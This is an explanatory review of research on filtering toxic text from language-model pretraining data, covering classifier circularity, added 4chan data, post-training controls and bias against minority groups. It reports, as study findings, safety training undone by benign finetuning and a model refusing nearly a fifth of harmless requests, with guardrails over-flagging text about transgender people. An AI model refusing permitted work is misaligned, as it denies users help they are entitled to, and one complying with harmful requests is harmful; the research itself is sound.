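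This comparison favours the classifier, because the Perspective API also scored the output. The word-list filter doesn't use Perspective, so its 25.6% reduction on C4 is the best sign that filtering does more than teach a model to avoid text that Perspective scores as toxic. It isn't a fully independent check, since both methods flag profanity.

Word lists have another drawback that these scores don't measure. *What Are They Filtering Out?* (2025) cites an earlier analysis that linked C4's filtering to a loss of terms for groups vulnerable to discrimination. *Toxicity of the Commons* (2024) cites evidence that blocking pornographic content also removes text by or about LGBTQ+ people and text in African American English.

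### Removing books or web pages

Longpre and colleagues trained models on the Pile with one source left out at a time. They found a similar trade-off, though they used no toxicity classifier to filter the data.

| Source removed | Share of the Pile | Identification | Generation | Question answering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common Crawl | 27% | −1.9 | −2.1 | −4.9 |
| OpenWebText2 | 7% | −1.5 | −5.2 | −1.4 |
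| Books | 7% | −1.3 | −6.2 | −2.8 |
| Wikipedia | 2% | −0.4 | +4.2 | −0.4 |
| Legal | 9% | −0.4 | +0.8 | −0.7 |
| Biomedical papers | 15% | −0.2 | −0.2 | −1.4 |
| Academic papers | 13% | 0.0 | −1.2 | +0.2 |
| Social | 1% | +0.1 | +0.4 | +0.3 |
| Code and mathematics | 19% | +0.2 | +0.6 | −0.2 |

Removing books, OpenWebText2 or Common Crawl lowered toxicity identification by 1.3% to 1.9%, while removing any other source changed it by 0.4% at most. These three removals also reduced toxic generation the most. Longpre and colleagues connect this to the high toxicity scores of books and web text.

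The evidence on generation is weaker than the evidence on identification. Leaving out Common Crawl slightly raised the rate of toxic continuations on harmless prompts, from 45.4% to 46.2%. Most of the overall fall comes from the bias prompts, where the rate went from 4.6% to 4.3%, with confidence intervals of about 0.6 to 0.7 points either way. Leaving out Wikipedia, which is only 2% of the corpus, changed the generation score twice as much as leaving out Common Crawl.

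Toxicity may not be why these sources help with identification either. Common Crawl's toxicity score is only 1.1 times the Pile's average, yet removing it did the most harm to both identification and question answering. Across the nine models, changes in performance on the two tasks have a correlation of about 0.87. Nine models are too few for a precise estimate, but the pattern suggests that books and web pages improve a model's general grasp of language, which helps it with both tasks. Some of the identification loss from toxicity filtering may also come from a weaker grasp of language.

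### Whether lost data explains the fall in question answering

The results of Longpre and colleagues are evidence against their suggestion that the fall in question answering might be due simply to the smaller amount of training text. Quality filtering at T = 0.9 removed 27% of C4 and improved the average by 1.4%, whereas toxicity filtering at T = 0.5 removed 24% and lowered it by 2.1%. The two models had almost the same amount of text to learn from, 166 and 171 billion tokens.

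The length of training is another reason to doubt that the filtered models did worse because they had less distinct text. The T = 0.7 toxicity filter left 194 billion tokens, and each model seems to have trained on only about 185 billion. The model trained on the filtered text would have seen as much distinct text as the unfiltered one, yet its score fell by 1.3%. A single fall of that size could be chance, but average performance got worse at each step from T = 0.95 to T = 0.3, including the steps where neither model would have run out of text.

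Even the T = 0.3 filter would have caused little repetition, whereas in the experiments by Mohri and colleagues, unfiltered text overtook filtered text only after many passes. The source removals also suggest that having less data did little harm by itself. Removing code and mathematics cut the Pile from 157 to 127 billion tokens, and the question-answering average fell by only 0.2%.

None of these comparisons isolates the effect of losing data. The quality filter could have hurt the model by shrinking the corpus and more than made up for it by removing clutter, and code may be of little use for answering questions. The missing experiment is a model trained on a *random* 76% of C4. If its performance also fell by about 2%, the smaller amount of text would explain the drop, and if it didn't fall, the cause would be the kind of text that the toxicity filter removes. *TBDFiltering* (2026) used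 such a control to test a quality filter, comparing models trained on 172 billion selected tokens with models trained on randomly sampled web text.

The toxicity filter disproportionately removes long documents, since highly toxic documents in C4 are about 2.5 times as long as the average document. At T = 0.5, the largest drops in performance were on Wikipedia questions (4.2%) and biomedical questions (3.3%), neither of which has an obvious connection with abuse. This may be because the filter removes informative pages about war, crime, sex or disease, but Longpre and colleagues did not test this.

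### One classifier as filter and judge

Perspective both filtered the training text and scored the models' output, so the generation results are partly circular. If it gives a low score to a subtle kind of insult, the filter leaves similar insults in the training data, the model learns to produce them, and Perspective gives those low scores too. The measured fall in toxic generation could therefore be larger than a human reader would notice. The identification results don't have this problem, because the models' answers were scored against separately labelled datasets rather than by Perspective.

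In their review of research that used Perspective, Hartmann and colleagues argue that using it both to filter training data and to score models for toxicity hides the classifier's errors. They report that Perspective misses implicit hate speech and over-flags LGBTQIA+ content and slurs that the targeted groups have reclaimed. A filter built on it would disproportionately remove the over-flagged writing, and a toxicity score from the same tool can't measure the loss. Longpre and colleagues did not test how well their models understood text from the affected groups.

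Hartmann and colleagues also cite a finding that Perspective scored only the first 501 characters of each input, a limit missing from its published documentation. If Longpre and colleagues submitted whole documents, the toxicity scores covered only the first fifth of the average C4 page and the first twelfth of the average Pile document. They do not describe how they handled long documents, but the high toxicity scores for books suggest that they may have split the text into pieces, since the first 501 characters of a novel are often little more than a title page.

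Perspective also changed over time. In *On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research*, Pozzobon, Ermis and colleagues (2023) used it in February 2023 to rescore RealToxicityPrompts, which had first been scored before September 2020. The number of toxic prompts fell from 21,744 to 11,676, or by 46% (the paper's text gives 49%). About 10,000 prompts went from toxic to non-toxic, and only 232 went the other way.

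Pozzobon and colleagues then rescored stored output from the 37 models in HELM, a public benchmark. The share of toxic output changed for 13 models, and 24 models changed rank. OpenAI's text-curie-001 moved from 35th to 23rd place when its toxic share fell from 10.7% to 9.0% for the same output. That relative fall of 16% is larger than the 9% that Longpre and colleagues measured for the T = 0.9 filter. If they had scored the filtered and unfiltered models many months apart, an update to Perspective could have produced an effect as large as a mild filter's. Longpre and colleagues acknowledge the problem and say they did most of the filtering and testing within a short period, which makes comparisons within the study safer than comparisons with other papers.

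Nobody will be able to repeat the measurements with Perspective after 31 December 2026, when the API closes. It stopped accepting requests for access after February 2026, and users get no direct help with moving to another tool. Hartmann and colleagues conclude that the closure makes benchmarks based on Perspective permanently irreproducible, because researchers can no longer recover or verify the scores. To preserve part of the record, they have released Perspective's scores for 5.9 million texts from 77 datasets.

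Researchers can use that archive to compare a new classifier with Perspective, but not to reproduce the filtered versions of C4 and the Pile or score a new model's output. Longpre and colleagues did not release their models either. A future team could still test the identification result by filtering a corpus with a different classifier and using the same labelled datasets. To test the toxic generation result, it would have to replace both the filter and the measure, so a different result would not show whether the original one was wrong.

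## Filtering toxic text before training or controlling it afterwards

Longpre and colleagues recommend pretraining models to recognise toxic text, even if those models also write more of it. They recommend that developers whose models have to handle toxic material go further and apply an inverse filter. They argue that after pretraining, developers can still correct a model that writes too much toxic text, by finetuning it on instructions or steering its choice of words as it writes. But finetuning won't easily make up for a failure to learn to recognise toxic text during pretraining.

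Longpre and colleagues partly tested the claim about recognition. The loss from filtering remained after finetuning on the labelled datasets, though more examples might have eliminated it. They cite other researchers' work on instruction tuning and steerable decoding to support the claim that later steps can curb toxic output, but they did not apply either method to their own models before measuring toxic generation.

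The recommendation also assumes that one model should both generate text and recognize toxicity. A company could instead strictly filter its text generator's training data and use a separate classifier to recognize toxicity. That option is much less appealing if a generator's own ability to recognize toxicity makes its output easy to control.

### Adding toxic text on purpose

Kenneth Li and three colleagues at Harvard tested that possibility in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*. Their reasoning starts from how a model stores concepts. As it reads, a language model turns text into long lists of numbers called activations, and many concepts correspond roughly to a direction in the space of those numbers. A model has more concepts than dimensions, so some directions must overlap. The team measured the overlap, or entanglement, of concept $i$ as

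$$E_i = \max_{j \neq i} |v_i \cdot v_j|$$

where $v_i$ is a vector of length 1 pointing in the concept's direction. A value of 0 means that the direction is at right angles to all the others, and 1 means that it lies along the same line as another. If the direction for toxicity overlapped heavily with one for anatomy, for example, pushing a model away from toxicity would also damage its writing about the body. In a toy model with 12 features and only four dimensions, features that were rare in the training data overlapped more with the others, and the overlap shrank as the team added examples of them.

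The team then trained versions of Olmo-1B, an open model with about a billion parameters, on a fixed amount of C4 plus text from 4chan, an anonymous forum known for unrestricted discussion. The 4chan share ranged from 0% to 25% in steps of five percentage points, which raised the total from 20 to 26 billion tokens. The team trained two models on each mixture, with different random seeds. Because the amount of C4 stayed the same, a loss of clean text can't explain the results.

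The extra toxic text barely affected general ability. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects, accuracy rose from 31.2% with no 4chan text to 32.8% at 20%, then fell to 31.4% at 25%. Average accuracy on eight other tests stayed at 51% or 52%. Toxicity detection improved steadily as the share of 4chan text grew, which supports the identification result in *A Pretrainer's Guide*. It also extends that result to models that were not finetuned for the task, since the Harvard team only prompted them with four worked examples.

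To test whether the models also represented toxicity more clearly, the team trained probes, which are simple classifiers that use only the activations from one part of a model. If a probe can separate toxic from harmless text, that part contains usable information about toxicity. The team trained one probe on each of the 384 attention heads in each model. Attention heads are the components that carry information from one word to another. Average accuracy was only about 0.9 percentage points higher in the model with 25% 4chan text (95% confidence interval 0.67 to 1.18), but that model also had more heads with very high accuracy.

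The main control method, inference-time intervention, uses those heads. It takes the 30 best, finds the direction that corresponds to toxicity in each, and shifts their activations away from it as the model generates text. The team compared this with a prompt asking for respectful output and with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which finetunes a model on pairs of answers so that it favours the preferred one. In the table, Perspective rates toxicity from 0 to 100, and the last column measures how badly the model predicts ordinary web text. Lower is better for both.

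| Control | 4chan share | Toxigen | RealToxicityPrompts | Prediction loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 41.4 | 31.2 | 2.60 |
| None | 10% | 49.5 | 46.1 | 2.62 |
| Prompt | 0% | 32.1 | 31.0 | 2.62 |
| Prompt | 10% | 29.1 | 24.8 | 2.62 |
| Weak intervention | 0% | 36.3 | 24.8 | 2.63 |
| Weak intervention | 10% | 16.3 | 20.1 | 2.65 |
| Medium intervention | 0% | 28.3 | 20.4 | 2.72 |
| Medium intervention | 10% | 8.2 | 14.3 | 2.85 |
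| Strong intervention | 0% | 19.8 | 13.3 | 2.88 |
| Strong intervention | 10% | 2.6 | 7.1 | 3.23 |
| DPO | 0% | 38.9 | 29.7 | 2.71 |
| DPO | 10% | 27.5 | 13.0 | 2.73 |

Without any control, the model trained on 4chan text was more toxic than the clean model, but it was less toxic whenever the same control was applied to both.

Comparing the two models at equal intervention strength makes the 4chan model look better than it should, though, because the stronger settings damaged its language more. Comparing them at similar prediction loss is fairer. Medium intervention on the 4chan model and strong intervention on the clean one gave similar losses (2.85 and 2.88). At those settings, the 4chan model was far less toxic on Toxigen (8.2 against 19.8) but slightly more toxic on RealToxicityPrompts (14.3 against 13.3).

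The DPO result is better evidence because the two losses are nearly equal, yet the 4chan model's score on RealToxicityPrompts was less than half the clean model's. Ordinary instruction finetuning gave the 4chan model a much smaller advantage on the same test, 25.8 against 28.0. But it still removed all the extra toxicity that the 4chan text had caused, and the recommendation in *A Pretrainer's Guide* depends on that.

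The Harvard team calls its result a "definitive answer" to whether to filter, which is too strong. Its models were small and trained on about an eighth as much text as those in *A Pretrainer's Guide*. The benefit under intervention peaked when 4chan text made up 10% of the training data, and the team says that developers would have to find the best share for their own models by experiment. Text from 4chan differs from C4 in style as well as toxicity. A real filter mostly removes milder material scattered through novels and web pages, and the experiment does not show that keeping such material makes a model easier to control.

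### Filtering compared with other methods

Filtering reduces toxic output, and it can work better than a standard form of post-training. In *IF-GUIDE*, Coalson, Bae and colleagues (2025) trained four models of up to about a billion parameters on a billion tokens of web text, repeated four times. They replaced any text they filtered out with clean text to keep the amount constant. The table shows the results for Pythia-1B, one of the larger models. Toxicity is the share of prompts for which at least one of 25 continuations was toxic, and accuracy is how often the model correctly predicted the last word of a story passage.

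| Method | Toxicity | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 59.1% | 50.9% |
| Banned-word filter | 44.8% | 49.8% |
| DPO | 43.3% | 54.4% |
| Toxicity filter | 35.7% | 49.1% |
| Reward-augmented decoding | 13.8% | 52.2% |
| IF-Guide | 6.5% | 46.4% |

The toxicity filter beat DPO on all four models. This was a best case for the filter, because the same classifier chose the text to remove and scored the output. When Coalson and colleagues rescored Pythia-1B's output with a classifier built to detect implicit toxicity, the filter and DPO scored about the same, at 41.0% and 40.6%. Reward-augmented decoding, in which a second model steers the choice of words during generation, beat both by a wide margin. That result supports the premise that developers can control toxic output after training, but the method needs extra computation for every answer.

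The experiment may also help explain why toxicity filtering hurt question answering in *A Pretrainer's Guide*. The toxicity filter lowered accuracy on the story passages in all four models, by 2% to 4% of the original figure, even though the filtered corpus was no smaller. Each drop alone could be due to chance, but together they suggest that toxic text can contain something useful to a model. DPO, by contrast, raised accuracy in all four models.

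IF-Guide, Coalson and colleagues' own method, keeps the toxic text and trains the model not to predict it. It estimates how much each training token raises the probability of toxic output, then selects a set $T$ of the worst offenders, about 2% of the total. If $p_j$ is the probability that the model gives to the actual token at position $j$, training minimises

$$-\sum_{j \notin T} \log p_j + \sum_{j \in T} \log p_j$$

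The first sum rewards the model for predicting ordinary tokens, as in normal training, and the second penalises it for predicting the selected ones. Training with this objective reduced toxicity the most but made the models noticeably worse at predicting ordinary text. When Coalson and colleagues used the same objective to finetune models after normal pretraining, toxicity fell by a similar amount, most of the decline in ordinary text prediction disappeared, and accuracy dropped by 1.4% at most. Finetuning therefore offers the better trade-off, although they present IF-Guide as a way to stop models from learning toxic behaviour in the first place.

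### Whether later control lasts

The best argument for acting during pretraining is that further finetuning can undo later safety training. In *Safety Pretraining*, Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025) scored web documents for safety and pretrained models of 1.7 billion parameters on different selections. After the same kind of safety training, all the models complied with almost no harmful requests. The researchers then finetuned them on harmless school mathematics problems, after which the model pretrained on unfiltered text complied with 38.8% of harmful requests.

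Filtering alone did not help. A model pretrained only on the safest documents complied with 43.8% of harmful requests. Maini and colleagues think the model could not learn how to respond to unsafe patterns because it had never seen them. Their experiment doesn't isolate that cause, since such a strict filter also removes much variety from the data.

Putting the removed material back in another form helped. Maini and colleagues had a language model rewrite moderately unsafe pages to add context. For example, a page showing a postcard of a lynching became a conversation in which a parent explains the history to a child. Adding the rewritten pages reduced compliance to 33.6%. Adding examples of refusals, made from the most harmful pages, reduced it to 25.1%, and adding texts that explain why such behaviour is wrong reduced it to 20.0%.

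They also marked unsafe passages with a warning tag during pretraining and steered the model away from continuations likely to produce the tag. Compliance with harmful requests then fell to about 8%, compared with about 30% when they introduced the tag only during finetuning. This difference counts against leaving all control until after pretraining. But the successful methods showed the model harmful subjects with an explanation or a label, so they are closer to the advice in *A Pretrainer's Guide* than to a toxicity filter. Compliance with harmful requests is also a different problem from abusive language.

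### Hazardous knowledge and toxic behaviour

Filtering has worked much better at removing specific knowledge. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) removed documents related to hazardous biology from the training data of models with 6.9 billion parameters. This greatly reduced the models' knowledge of the subject without measurably reducing their general abilities. The effect also held up far better under further training than safeguards added after pretraining.

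To reconcile this with the results on toxic text, O'Brien and colleagues speculate that knowledge differs from propensities. A technical fact is precise and appears in few documents, so a model that never reads them is unlikely to work it out. A propensity, such as a tendency to insult people or to go along with harmful requests, needs no precise knowledge, and a model can pick it up from many kinds of text. O'Brien and colleagues did not train models on data filtered for toxicity, but they retested models from *Safety Pretraining* and found that the filtered ones did not consistently keep their safety training better than unfiltered ones.

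The distinction may also explain the trade-off in *A Pretrainer's Guide*. A model needs to know slurs, stereotypes and coded expressions to recognise veiled hate speech, and a filter can remove much of that knowledge. It needs very little knowledge to produce crude abuse, so some of that behaviour survives even a strict filter. On this reading, a toxicity filter removes the useful knowledge more reliably than the unwanted behaviour. However, the strictest filter halved toxic generation on harmless prompts and reduced toxicity identification by only a few per cent, which doesn't fit this explanation neatly.

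Removing knowledge from the training data also has limits, because a filtered model can still use information in a prompt. O'Brien and colleagues therefore recommend combining filters with later safeguards.

### Text about minority groups

Both filters and later controls can suppress harmless text by or about minority groups. The preprint by Longpre and colleagues describes two findings from 2021. Welbl and colleagues found that using a toxicity classifier reduced toxic output more than filtering the data did, but Xu and colleagues found that using a classifier this way left models worst at predicting text from under-represented communities. Gururangan and colleagues found a similar problem with quality filters in 2022. Their version of GPT-3's quality filter favoured writing associated with wealthier postcodes, and its scores did not track factual accuracy or literary acclaim.

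In *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models*, Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues (2026) ran four pretraining filters and three guardrails on sentences from Common Crawl that mention gender or regional origin. A guardrail is a separate model that checks prompts and answers while a system is in use. The table shows the share of sentences that the C4 banned-word list and each guardrail flagged.

| System | Cisgender people | Transgender people | Men | Women |
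|---|---|---|---|---|
| C4 word list (filter) | 48.5% | 76.8% | 47.3% | 61.4% |
| Llama-Guard (guardrail) | 21.5% | 38.1% | 19.4% | 30.1% |
| MD-Judge (guardrail) | 33.0% | 48.1% | 31.3% | 43.3% |
| Qwen3Guard (guardrail) | 43.6% | 68.3% | 42.1% | 56.5% |

These rates come from sentences that at least one of the four filters flagged, so they don't measure how much of all web text about each group a filter would remove. The filters also differed in which group they flagged more often. A list of racist and misogynist slurs flagged 3.5% of the sentences about transgender people and 5.7% of those about cisgender people, because it contains no slurs aimed at transgender people.

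Stranisci and colleagues also asked two linguistics students to judge 500 sentences. The students would have kept 88.5% of what the filters flagged and 91.3% of what the guardrails flagged. Those figures probably exaggerate the usual error rate, since the researchers chose many sentences on which the systems disagreed. And two students can't represent the range of opinion about what is harmful.

The audit suggests that a model trained on filtered text may learn less about some groups than others, and correcting this would require more training. The same bias may cause guardrails to block harmless questions and answers about these groups, but developers can correct or replace a guardrail without changing the model. An inverse filter would keep most of the wrongly flagged text, but it would also keep real abuse of the same groups.

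### What developers do

Some developers still filter toxic text before training. *Apertus* (2025) describes a multilingual model whose developers trained a separate toxicity classifier for each language and removed the highest-scoring 5% of documents in that language. A fixed share is simple to apply, but it removes the same proportion of documents from a language with little abusive text as from one with a lot.

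Developers also train models for safety after pretraining. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes this process for Beam, a 501-billion-parameter model. In Reflection AI's tests, the finished model refused or redirected 88.9% of harmful requests but complied with only 81.5% of harmless ones.
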